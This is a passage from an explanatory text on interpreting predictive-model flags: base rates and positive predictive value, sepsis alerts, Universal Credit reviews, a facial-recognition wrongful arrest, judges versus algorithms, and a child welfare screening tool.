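|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 980 | 1,140 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 8,820 | 8,860 |
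| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,140 flagged patients, 160 have the condition, so the positive predictive value (PPV) is 14 per cent. The false alarms outnumber the correct flags because 49 times as many patients are without the condition as have it.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer for any base rate b, sensitivity Se and specificity Sp:

PPV = b × Se / (b × Se + (1 − b) × (1 − Sp))

The top of the fraction is the share of all patients who have the condition and get a flag. The bottom is the share who get a flag for any reason. (The earlier formula for false discoveries has the same form, but counts patterns instead of cases.)

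With the same sensitivity and specificity, the PPV would be 47 per cent at a base rate of 10 per cent, and under 1 per cent at a base rate of 0.1 per cent. A developer who tested this model on equal numbers of sick and healthy people would find that 89 per cent of flags in that sample were correct, but the hospital could not use that figure because its own base rate is different.

The PPV is also an average over everyone flagged. A patient far above the threshold is usually more likely to have the condition than one just above it.

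### Adding what the reviewer knows

Further evidence is easier to add using odds. Before the flag, the odds that a patient has the condition are 2 to 98. Evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how common the evidence is among people with the condition divided by how common it is among people without it. The flag's likelihood ratio is 80/10, or 8, so the odds become 16 to 98, which is again a probability of 14 per cent.

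Now suppose a nurse examines the flagged patients for a sign that occurs in 75 per cent of patients with the condition and 15 per cent of those without it, a likelihood ratio of 5. If the sign is independent of the flag, both among patients who have the condition and among those who don't, she will find it in 120 of the 160 correct flags and 147 of the 980 false alarms. A flagged patient with the sign therefore has a 45 per cent chance of having the condition (120 of 267), and one without the sign has a 5 per cent chance (40 of 873).

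The result is very different if the model already used the sign to calculate the score. Most flagged patients will then have the sign, whether or not they are ill, because it helped to get them flagged. Suppose the sign is present in 144 of the 160 correct flags and 833 of the 980 false alarms. A flagged patient with the sign then has a 144 in 977 chance of being ill, or 15 per cent, which is hardly more than for flagged patients overall. A nurse who still multiplied the odds by 5 would put the chance at 45 per cent. The nurse would be counting the sign twice, the same error that occurred when people repeated a model's own estimates back to it.

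A reviewer therefore needs to work out what she knows about this case that the model did not use, which requires a list of the model's inputs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* lists them for the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, the hospital alert described earlier. They include age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nursing assessments, medication and procedures. A doctor who opens the chart after an alert and notices a fast pulse has probably learned nothing new. She might learn more from how the patient looks now, what his wife says about last night, or a test result that arrived after the model calculated the score. She might also discover that a recorded temperature belongs to someone else, which is a reason to trust the flag less.

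### Sepsis alerts in American hospitals

In the outside validation mentioned earlier, published in 2021, the first Epic model missed 67 per cent of sepsis cases and flagged 18 per cent of inpatients. If 7 per cent of those inpatients had sepsis, about 13 per cent of alerts were correct. About 6 per cent of the patients without an alert also had sepsis, so a doctor would have learned almost nothing from the absence of an alert. Results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside validations with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

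In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can adjust to their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. In each system, they set the threshold to flag 60 per cent of sepsis cases before onset.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
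|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate among the visits tested | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold (score out of 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. At the same sensitivity, the old version had a PPV of 7 to 14 per cent. But even at the best site, about three in four patients flagged by the new version did not develop sepsis. As in the worked example, the base rate affects how often flags are correct. The model separated patients best at MetroHealth, yet its flags there were correct less often than in Oregon, where sepsis was over three times as common. With Oregon's base rate, about half of MetroHealth's flags would have been correct.

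These percentages are the share of flagged patients who develop sepsis at some point during the visit. A nurse deciding whether to go to the bedside now needs to know how likely sepsis is in the next few hours. The model recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes, and at Michigan only one in 69 scores above the threshold came from a patient who developed sepsis within the next four hours. At Emory it was one in 24. A hospital that quotes a PPV should say whether it counted patients or scores, and over what period.

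The figures also exclude patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, because Epic advises against using scores from that time if no blood count is available. These patients made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the alerts caught about 42 per cent of the total, not 60. The study may also overstate accuracy because the alerts were live, and a doctor who saw one may have ordered the antibiotics and cultures that the researchers used to define sepsis. But the rate of sepsis did not change after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect less likely.

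With the first version, a doctor could also have counted her own suspicion twice, because antibiotics were one of its inputs. If she suspected an infection and prescribed them, the patient's score would have risen, and she might have taken the resulting alert as confirmation. Wong and colleagues therefore also tested the new version using only scores from before a doctor had ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test. Its AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, so its scores don't just reflect what doctors already suspect.

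### How sure to be before acting

A PPV of 14 per cent may be ample for one action and far too low for another. Let p be the probability that a case has the condition. Let F be the cost of acting on a case that doesn't have it, and M the cost of failing to act on a case that does. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and not acting has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is better when

(1 − p) × F < p × M, which is the same as p > F / (F + M)

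If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the organisation should act when the probability that the flag is correct is above 50 per cent. The threshold falls to 10 per cent if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and rises to 90 per cent if a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss.

Suppose that in the hospital example a missed case does 20 units of harm, an unnecessary bedside check does 1, and giving a harmful drug to someone who doesn't need it does 20. The hospital should check anyone whose probability is above about 5 per cent (1/21) but give the drug only above 50 per cent (20/40). A 14 per cent flag therefore justifies examining a patient but not giving him the drug. Even for the patient with the nurse's independent sign, at 45 per cent, the hospital needs a little more evidence before giving the drug.

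So a flag to look and a flag to act need separate thresholds. A low threshold for looking makes sense only if someone does look, what they find can change the decision, and staff have time for all the extra checks. If the bedside check would detect only half of the cases, the benefit of looking is halved and the threshold for looking rises from 5 to 9 per cent.

A model's builders can tell a hospital how many correct flags, false alarms and misses to expect at each threshold, but not how many unnecessary checks are worth one earlier diagnosis, because that depends on what the hospital's patients stand to lose and what its nurses would otherwise be doing. The hospital also has to answer for the result. Even the results at a given threshold vary by site. Catching 60 per cent of sepsis cases took a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a single vendor default would have performed quite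 differently at the two.

Maria Lungu and Steven Johnson, who study how police use AI, write in Salon that vendors or agencies set such thresholds quietly, even though these determine when police act. They describe a Baltimore student whom police handcuffed in October 2025 after a camera system flagged a bag of crisps in his pocket as a gun.

### Universal Credit reviews

In 2026 the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) disclosed that it was testing a machine-learning model to help select claims for review under Universal Credit, a means-tested benefit. A DWP spokesperson says in IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* that staff will always make the decision on a selected claim. The model's output is therefore a reason to examine the claim.

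That October, a minister told an MP that the department does not use machine learning to "refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). This is compatible with the trial if a review does not count as a fraud investigation, but someone who read only her answer might conclude that no model was involved in selecting claims. The MP had also asked what share of referrals were upheld, but the minister gave no figure.

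According to news reports, only 21 per cent of reviews find a payment error. IBTimes UK attributes this figure to research by the Administrative Fairness Lab, but the same percentage appears in DWP's own data. DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) counts 1,149,940 reviews from the scheme's start in 2022 to March 2025, of which 243,600 found something incorrect. These include underpaid as well as overpaid claims, and an incorrect claim need not be fraudulent. The data end before DWP disclosed the trial, so the 21 per cent is best read as the PPV of earlier ways of choosing claims and is not evidence of how well the new model works.

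The share fell from 32 per cent in the first year to 24 and then 20 per cent, while the number of reviews rose from about 24,000 to 924,000. DWP had expected about 30 per cent throughout, according to the Child Poverty Action Group's guide *DWP's Targeted Case Review*. The share may have fallen because an organisation working down a list of risky claims reaches less risky ones as it expands. DWP was also taking on thousands of reviewers, who may have missed more errors at first.

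To judge the new model, DWP would need to compare the claims it picks with a random sample reviewed in the same way. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) gives the official overpayment rate for Universal Credit as 9.7 per cent, but this rate cannot replace the sample because it is the share of money overpaid, not the share of claims.

DWP has made this kind of comparison for a different model, which flags risky requests for advance payments. The National Audit Office reports that DWP found the model about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as a random control sample, but also that it referred too many older claimants and non-UK nationals. The fraud rate among flagged requests could still be low. If 2 per cent of random requests were fraudulent, for example, 6 per cent of flagged ones would be. DWP told a parliamentary committee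 that staff had rejected about 7,000 flagged requests in three years, saving less than £5 million directly. The PPV can't be calculated from these figures because they don't include the total number of requests flagged.

DWP estimates that the 2024–25 reviews saved £901 million, or about £975 per review, including overpayments it assumes would have continued. On average, reviewing is worthwhile if the staff time and the burden on the claimant together cost less than that. The average does not show that the last 100,000 reviews were worthwhile, since they may have found fewer errors than most.

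The burden on claimants is the hardest part to estimate. According to Polish Express' *Inwazyjne kontrole osób na zasiłkach i emerytów*, they have 14 days to produce evidence, sometimes from years earlier, and may lose the benefit if they don't. For *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) interviewed 22 people who had been through a review. 22 interviews can show what kinds of harm occur, but not how common they are.

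For some people the harm is severe. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes a 64-year-old woman in Bristol who attempted suicide because of the distress caused by a review that began in 2024. DWP opened a second review less than three months after the first ended, although it is supposed to wait at least six. The article does not say how DWP selected her, so a model may not have been involved. The first review would probably count as a success in the statistics because DWP told her to repay nearly £2,000, but an independent examiner later found that DWP had given her wrong advice about her service charges.

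In another scheme, banks check accounts against eligibility rules, and DWP clearly distinguishes looking into a flagged case from acting on it. DWP's *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive* states, "A flag does not indicate fraud or wrongdoing." But the threshold for looking into a case should also account for the harm this can do, which may be far greater for a claimant whose doctor has warned of a suicide risk than for most people. If a reviewer has the doctor's letter, that warning ought to change the decision, even if it has no bearing on whether the claim is correct.

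### The arrest of Angela Lipps

US marshals arrested Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother, in Tennessee on 14 July 2025. She says they arrested her at gunpoint while she was looking after four children (WITN, *Grandmother says she was wrongfully put in jail for a crime*, 2026). Police in Fargo, North Dakota, were investigating a woman who had used a fake US Army identity card that spring to withdraw thousands of dollars from banks. Lipps says she had never been to North Dakota.

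The lead came from Clearview AI facial recognition software used by police in neighbouring West Fargo. According to the Fargo police chief, quoted by PPC Land, the software had found "a potential suspect with similar features". A Fargo detective then wrote that Lipps appeared to match the suspect in facial features, body type and hairstyle. Nobody from the department contacted her before the arrest.

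Base rates make such a match weaker than it looks. Suppose a search covers photographs of 10 million people, including the culprit, and the software always finds the culprit but also has a one-in-a-million chance of matching any innocent person. It will return about ten innocent people along with the culprit, so each match has a 1 in 11 chance of being right. If the culprit's photograph may not be in the collection, the chance is lower still. (These numbers are invented; the real ones for this search are not public.)

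The detective's comparison added little to this. The software had picked Lipps out because her face resembled the suspect's, so anyone comparing the faces again was bound to see a resemblance. Body type and hairstyle were partly new information, but many women share them. People are also poor at comparing faces. The Volokh Conspiracy's *System Errors and Due Process* cites research in which participants comparing high-quality passport photographs made errors half the time. It also cites a National Academy of Sciences report warning that calling a match "strong" can bias the reviewer.

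Bank records, which were evidence independent of Lipps's face, placed her more than 1,200 miles away at the time of the frauds, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tennessee grandmother wrongly jailed for six months, latest victim of AI-driven misidentification*. Suppose there was a 1 per cent chance of finding such records if she was guilty and a 90 per cent chance if she was innocent. The likelihood ratio is 1/90, so odds of guilt of 1 to 10 fall to 1 to 900. A phone call before the arrest might have been enough to start checking where she had been.

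Instead, Lipps spent more than five months in custody. She left jail on 24 December 2025, the day after prosecutors dismissed the charges without prejudice, so they could bring them again, The Jerusalem Post reports. The police had treated a flag that justified further enquiries as grounds for an arrest, a step that jails an innocent person if the flag is wrong. In March 2026 the Fargo police chief apologised for mistakes in the case, according to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026), but the police refused to apologise to Lipps herself, according to the headline of Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma Jailed on Bogus AI* (2026). The department has since adopted a formal policy on facial recognition, its interim chief told A&E Crime + Investigation.

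Tom's Hardware counts Lipps as at least the ninth American misidentified this way, and the ACLU of Georgia, a civil liberties group, lists more than a dozen wrongful arrests. Neither count is enough to calculate an error rate, because neither includes the arrests in which the match was right.

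## Who is able to judge which question

Most questions about an indicator need knowledge that only some people have, so an organisation should settle in advance who answers which. Angela Lipps, for example, could have told the Fargo police where she had been that spring, but they would have had to ask someone else, perhaps the software's makers, how often the software matches the wrong face.

| Question | Who should lead | What they need from others |
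|---|---|---|
| Is the pattern more than chance? | Data scientists | Experts' expectations, written down before anyone sees results, and a validator's test on fresh cases |
| Does the model rely on a shortcut? | Data scientists and domain experts together | Front-line staff's knowledge of how the records come about |
| Is the pattern causal? | Domain experts, who draw the causal graph, and data scientists, who test it | Front-line staff's account of what happens in which order |
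| Does the label mean what people think it means? | Domain experts | Front-line staff on how they fill in the record, and affected people on what it leaves out |
| Is this flag correct? | The front-line worker handling the case | The flagged person's account, plus the base rate and the list of model inputs from the data scientists |

One person can fill two of these roles, as when a physician is both the domain expert and the one treating the patient.

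Data scientists see all the cases at once, and they know how many analyses failed before one succeeded. Domain experts can say how one thing might affect another, which the data alone can't show. Front-line staff know details such as whether they enter a diagnosis on arrival or after discharge. Validators did not build the model, so they have less reason to want it to pass. The people affected often know things nobody recorded, such as that relatives have promised to bring a defendant to court. They also have a stake in the answer, so someone has to check what they report.

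### Extra knowledge and extra noise

Knowing more than the model does not guarantee a better judgement. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and risk scores, express the difference like this:

model's prediction = f(X)

human's prediction = g(X, U, ε)

X is the information in the record, such as age and past convictions. U is information available to a person but not to the model, such as remorse or a gang tattoo. ε is noise, such as fatigue, a defendant's manner, or anything else that sways the judge but gives her little information about the risk. The functions f and g describe how the model and the person, respectively, turn information into a prediction. A person can also make mistakes in this step, for instance by giving a recorded fact too much weight.

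Suppose a group of defendants has a 30 per cent risk of missing court, based on the recorded facts. An unrecorded fact makes the true risk 20 per cent for half of them and 40 per cent for the other half. The model predicts 30 per cent for everyone, so it is always off by 10 points. A judge notices the fact and weighs it correctly, but her mood pushes each estimate up or down by 15 points. Her estimates are therefore less accurate than the model's, even though she uses a fact the model lacks. They would be more accurate than the model's if her mood moved them by only 5 points.

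An analyst can test this by fitting a second model to the judge's past decisions, using only the record. That model would predict her average estimate, 30 per cent, and so leave out both the unrecorded fact and her mood. If the model is more accurate than she is, the noise in her judgments reduces her accuracy more than her extra knowledge improves it.

### The case against expert judgement

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared simple statistical formulas with forecasts by people, mostly clinical psychologists. The outcomes included academic success, recidivism and violence. As Kahneman and Klein recount in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, the formulas were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information the clinicians had. Meehl thought this was partly because clinicians ignored base rates when they discussed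 individual patients.

In 1970, Goldberg applied the test described above to 29 clinicians who had judged from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a model to each clinician's judgements, and on new cases the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Kahneman and Klein see the clinicians' inconsistency as the only plausible explanation. But the clinicians saw only the test profiles, so they had no extra information to make up for that inconsistency. A doctor at the bedside, who can observe facts that aren't recorded, might do better against a model of her own judgements.

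Those studies concern single cases, but experts can also misjudge patterns. In the 1960s the psychologists Loren and Jean Chapman asked clinicians which features of a patient's drawing of a person went with which symptoms. They then showed students drawings labelled with symptoms, paired so that the features and symptoms were unrelated. The students reported much the same links as the clinicians, such as unusual eyes in drawings by suspicious patients. The Chapmans called this illusory correlation.

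A clinician can keep believing that suspicious patients tend to draw unusual eyes even when there is no such link. Suppose 40 of 100 suspicious patients draw unusual eyes, and so do 80 of 200 other patients. The rate is 40 per cent in both groups, but a clinician who remembers the 40 striking cases will be sure that she has seen the link. When an expert says that a model's pattern matches her experience, someone should count the cases, including those that did not fit.

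### When to trust an expert's intuition

In a 2009 article, Kahneman and Klein agreed on two conditions for trusting intuition, although Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting its errors and Klein had spent his studying people whose intuition works. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the person must have had an adequate chance to learn them through practice and good feedback.

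Nurses in neonatal intensive care can meet both conditions. A serious infection probably gives early signs, and the nurse soon finds out whether the baby was ill. Researchers studied nurses who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but who at first could not say how. The researchers went through specific incidents with them and identified the cues they used. Some of these cues had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. An organisation should therefore not dismiss a skilled person's judgement just because she can't explain it straight away.

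Bail judges are in a worse position. The cues they have are fairly weak. In one systematic review cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, six pretrial risk tools had AUCs of only 0.64 to 0.73. Judges also get poor feedback. A judge never learns what the people she detained would have done, and if someone she released is arrested again, another judge may well hear the new case. She can decide thousands of cases without finding out which of her hunches were right.

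Shanteau's 1992 review fits this contrast only partly. It lists court judges and personnel selectors among the occupations in which experienced people performed poorly, but nurses and physicians appear on both the good and poor lists. Kahneman and Klein think such mixed results are normal. An auditor, for example, may be expert at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. So an organisation should apply the two conditions to the task rather than the job title.

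Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He examined their tongues without washing his hands between patients, which gave them the disease he had predicted. A benefits reviewer who searches hardest through the claims she already suspects has a milder version of this problem, because a more thorough search will find more errors.

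Confidence is no substitute for these conditions. As a young army psychologist in Israel, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how they would do. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt that he understood each candidate.

### New York judges and a simulated algorithm

Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges with a machine-learning model on records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They report in the published version that ranking defendants by the model's predicted risk could cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without more crime. In these data, "crime" mainly means failing to appear in court, the only risk judges were supposed to consider under state law.

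These gains come from a simulation that assumes judges would always follow the model. It also assumes that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records, but the researchers found broadly similar results under fairly extreme assumptions about how much unrecorded facts matter.

Another part of the study needs no guesses about what detained people would have done. The researchers sorted judges into five groups by leniency. The second most lenient group jailed 6.6 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient group did, and had 9.9 per cent less crime. If the extra detentions had gone to the riskiest people whom the most lenient judges released, crime would have fallen by 20.1 per cent. The stricter judges had instead picked people from across the whole range of predicted risk. (This comparison would be unfair if the most lenient judges were unusually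 good at using unrecorded facts, but the researchers found no sign of that.)

They also built a model that predicted the judges' own decisions, and it beat the judges by a wide margin. As in Goldberg's study, the noise in the judges' decisions outweighed whatever extra knowledge they had.

Other evidence is more mixed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Rambachan reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges want, and estimated that at least 20 per cent of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting risk. Replacing their decisions with an algorithm's where those mistakes occur improved results, but whether replacing every decision did so depended on the policymaker's preferences. Whether an algorithm outperforms judges also depends partly on the algorithm. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the Public Safety Assessment, a simple points-based tool, made more errors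 than unaided judges and recommended cash bail too often.

### Judges whose overrides helped

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 cases decided by 62 judges who had a risk score in front of them, in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 12 per cent of recommendations to release and 54 per cent of recommendations to detain, or 18 per cent of all recommendations.

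A judge may override the algorithm because her values make her stricter or more lenient than its designers, or because she disagrees with it about who is risky. To isolate her skill at judging risk, the researchers compared the rate of misconduct (missing court or being arrested again) among defendants she released with the rate if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants. Because the court assigned cases more or less at random, the researchers could estimate the missing outcomes for detained defendants by extrapolating from judges who released nearly everyone.

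An estimated 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69 per cent did worse than picking people at random. On average, overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. The estimates suggest that the judges detained safer people than they released. They released 83 per cent of defendants, and 15.9 per cent of those released committed misconduct. The estimated rate if everyone had been released is 14.7 per cent, which implies a rate of about 9 per cent among the detained defendants. However, the margin of error is wide enough that the two groups may have been equally risky.

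The remaining 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm. This share is also uncertain, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points, and the share fell to 5 per cent when the researchers compared the judges with a more sophisticated algorithm. But the differences between judges were not just luck, since a judge's results in the first half of her cases predicted her results in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise.

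To find out what the better judges did, Angelova and colleagues divided all 62 into a stronger and a weaker group. Both overrode about equally often and weighed the facts used by the algorithm in nearly the same way. They differed in how they used other facts:

- The weaker judges were harder on defendants with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, which say little about risk. They were more likely than the stronger judges to release people for whom a pretrial officer had noted aggravating factors, which do predict misconduct.
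- After a hearing about someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges released fewer people in unrelated cases. Their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the stronger judges' rate hardly moved.
- In a survey of 28 of the judges about setting money bail, the stronger ones reported giving more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less to race.

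The stronger judges also did better than models of their own decisions, while the weaker judges did worse. Unrecorded facts helped the stronger judges but added noise to the weaker judges' decisions.

The model's builders could have obtained some of these facts. Judges in this city usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, so much of what they knew was on paper. A data scientist could test whether adding that information improves the algorithm, as Angelova and colleagues suggest.

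A court would find it harder to identify its best judges. Neither years of experience nor a law degree predicted who did well. Former police officers were less likely to be in the stronger group, but no other characteristic had a statistically significant link to performance. Even with about 600 cases per judge, the estimates were too imprecise to rate most judges reliably. A hospital or benefits office with fewer cases per decision-maker should be slow to conclude that someone's overrides are good or bad.

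### Who interprets in practice

In some organisations, the person who interprets a prediction neither built the model nor makes the decision. Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva spent 31 months studying the Dutch police as they introduced a model that predicted crime incidents. Intelligence officers had to translate its output for police managers but could not see how the model reached its predictions. At first the officers passed the predictions on, later they began to explain them, and eventually they replaced them with their own judgements. They may have had good reasons, but a manager who receives such a judgement can easily mistake it for the model's prediction.

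Radiologists can find a tool just as hard to interpret, even within their own specialty. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina observed three departments of a large American hospital that used AI tools for breast cancer, lung cancer and bone age. The tools' results often differed from the radiologists' first judgement and came without an explanation. Only one department consistently used the results in its final judgements, and its radiologists had worked to relate the tool's findings to their own.

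The same three researchers also followed hospital managers evaluating five AI tools. Each tool had scored well against labels made by qualified experts, but none met expectations in practice. The labels recorded the experts' answers but not the methods they use to handle uncertainty in real cases. High accuracy against such labels shows that a model agrees with the people who made them, so someone has to ask how those people reached their answers and how often they disagreed.

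Agreement between experts and a model can mislead in the same way. The Dutch transport inspectors described earlier agreed with their model even when it was wrong. In Hoogland and colleagues' method, inspectors assessed each vehicle before seeing the model's assessment, so they were probably not just deferring to it. They did have an advantage over the model, since they learned a great deal from a vehicle's appearance at the roadside, which the data did not capture.

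### Experts alone or a mixed group

The argument for leaving interpretation to domain experts is that only they know what the variables mean. The doctors in the pneumonia case recognised at once that asthma should not lower a patient's priority, which a computer scientist might have missed. But they saw the model's rule about asthma only because computer scientists had built a readable model and shown it to them. Experts are also poorly placed to judge whether a pattern is due to chance, and the bail studies suggest that many are worse at judging individual cases than they believe.

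A mixed group can judge more of the questions, but it can also fail. If the data scientist presents the result first, the experts may simply think of a reason for it. If one person translates between the two sides, that person's view can replace both of theirs, as happened in the Dutch police. None of these studies compared a mixed group with experts working alone on the same model, so the case for a mixed group rests on what each occupation cannot judge, not on a measured improvement.

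On balance, a mixed group is preferable for judging patterns, provided that its members write down answers to their own questions before they meet. There is rarely time to meet about a single flagged case, so the front-line worker has to judge it. She should record any fact that led her to depart from the score, so that a data scientist can later count how often such facts led to the right judgment.

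## What people do when shown a score

People who see a score can rely on it too much or too little. Automation bias means following a system's output, or taking the lack of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong, despite available evidence to the contrary. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a system's advice when it would have improved the decision, or when the person would have taken the same advice from a colleague. Researchers have found both, but some groups of professionals show little sign of either.

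### Relying too much and too little

Automation bias leads to errors of omission and errors of commission. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no warning. For example, a nurse does not check on a deteriorating patient because no sepsis alert appeared. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output, such as when a doctor orders an invasive test because of a false alarm that the patient's chart contradicts.

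Algorithm aversion often begins when people see a system make a mistake. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey showed in 2015 that people then discount its forecasts, even when it is still more accurate than the human alternative. But people do not always distrust algorithms at first. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore found that lay people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to the same advice from a person.

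Whether people rely on a score too much or too little seems to depend on the task and on how much of it is automated. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) points out that most findings of automation bias come from diagnostic tasks, such as monitoring a cockpit or reading a medical scan, where someone could in principle check the answer. Most findings of algorithm aversion come from forecasting, such as predicting sales or whether a defendant will come to court. Even the best forecasts are often wrong, so people who use them see many mistakes. The contrast may also partly reflect which tasks researchers chose to study. Complex tasks and time pressure increase over-reliance, while having to answer to others for a decision reduces it.

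Judging whether people use advice well requires comparing how often they follow it when it is right with how often they follow it when it is wrong. The overall share they follow is not enough. Suppose a system gives two reviewers the same 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 80 are right, and each reviewer follows 80. The first follows all the right ones and rejects all the wrong ones, so she makes no errors. The second follows 80 per cent of the right ones and 80 per cent of the wrong ones, so he makes 32 errors by rejecting 16 right recommendations and following 16 wrong ones. He would have made only 20 errors if he had followed them all.

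A score usually covers only part of what matters to a decision, so someone may believe the score and still decide differently for another reason. Disagreeing with a score is therefore not always a sign of algorithm aversion.

### Wrong scores at a child welfare hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made this comparison possible with real decisions. Staff at the county's child welfare hotline take calls about possible neglect or maltreatment and decide whether to "screen in" each case (send someone to investigate). In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which draws on hundreds of items in public records, such as earlier welfare cases, criminal history and behavioural health.

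The tool used two models, one to predict whether the authorities would remove a child from home and the other to predict whether someone would report the child again. Staff saw one number from 1 to 20, the highest score that either model gave any child in the case. If the removal score was 18 or more, the tool also marked the case as a mandatory screen-in, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

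For at least the first year and a half, some of the database queries wrongly returned zero, so the model could score a parent with a criminal record, for example, as if they had none. Staff did not know about the fault. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off, usually too low. The county later recalculated the scores with the correct records and let researchers compare them with the originals.

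De-Arteaga and colleagues analysed 11,802 referrals (calls about one or more children), leaving out those that the law required staff to investigate.

| Referrals | Share screened in |
|---|---|
| All those shown as mandatory | 66% |
| Those wrongly shown as mandatory | 57% |
| Shown a score of 11 to 15 that was too low | Almost 60% |
| Shown a score of 11 to 15 that was correct or too high | About 30% |

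Staff were therefore less likely to follow a mandatory flag when it was wrong. They were also much better than chance at finding children whose risk the tool had underestimated. When the correct score would have triggered a mandatory flag, they screened the case in about equally often whatever score they saw, even if the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

The investigators' findings suggest that these were good decisions. Among investigated cases with a score of 11 to 15, the county opened a welfare case for more than half of those the tool had underestimated, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

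Staff were worse at correcting scores that were too high. Outside the top range of scores, they screened in overestimated cases about as often as correctly scored ones. Even in the top range, they screened in more than half of the cases wrongly shown as mandatory, compared with about 45 per cent of all cases. An unnecessary investigation burdens a family, but missing a child in danger can be far worse, so staff may have had good reason to correct low scores more readily than high ones.

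Staff paid some attention to the tool. Before it was introduced, they screened in 58 per cent of the cases it would have made mandatory. Afterwards they screened in 71 per cent of such cases, while the overall screen-in rate hardly changed. Some of this increase may have come from the need for a supervisor's approval rather than from belief in the score.

### Why the hotline staff did well

De-Arteaga and colleagues give two main reasons. First, staff heard the call and could open the original records, which were correct when the tool's inputs were not. Second, they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the records without it. The researchers also note that the tool showed only a number. A list of its inputs might have exposed the false zeros, or it might have discouraged staff from opening the records.

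Staff also had time to think. Taking a call and completing the report took 25 to 35 minutes on average, according to *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022). The order of the steps may have helped too, but accounts of it differ. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) reports that caseworkers made a recommendation before they ran the tool, while Cheng and Chouldechova describe them as seeing the score first.

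Later work casts some doubt on the second reason. Cheng and Chouldechova compared senior staff, who had handled at least 300 referrals both before and after the tool arrived, with junior staff, who had started afterwards. The juniors' decisions followed the scores more closely, and the seniors screened in far more cases even when the score and other facts were the same. But there was no evidence that seniors were better at making up for the wrong scores. Access to the records may therefore have mattered more than experience without the tool. Still, the juniors worked alongside people who had that experience, and an office where nobody has it might do worse. (Whether staff lose the skill over time is a separate question, which an organisation has to monitor.)

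The study is retrospective, so the researchers could not remove one feature of the hotline, such as access to the records, and see what changed. The fault also did not affect families at random. Replacing a value with zero matters only if the true value is not zero, so the fault affected families who had a history in the records. Those families may have differed from others in ways that staff could hear on the phone.

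The Allegheny results are good evidence that people with their own information can avoid being misled by a wrong score, but weaker evidence that people can look at a score and tell that it is wrong. They don't show that anyone noticed an error. Someone who read the records carefully and never looked at the score would also have screened in more of the underestimated families, because their records were worse than the score implied. Whether staff noticed the errors makes no difference to the children, but it matters to another organisation that hopes its staff will detect them.

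### Racial gaps at the hotline

Cheng and colleagues asked what would have happened if the tool had made the decisions alone. They assumed it would screen in every child with a corrected score of 15 or more, which gives an overall screen-in rate close to the real one.

| | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 points |
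| Staff with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 points |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 71% | 51% | 20 points |

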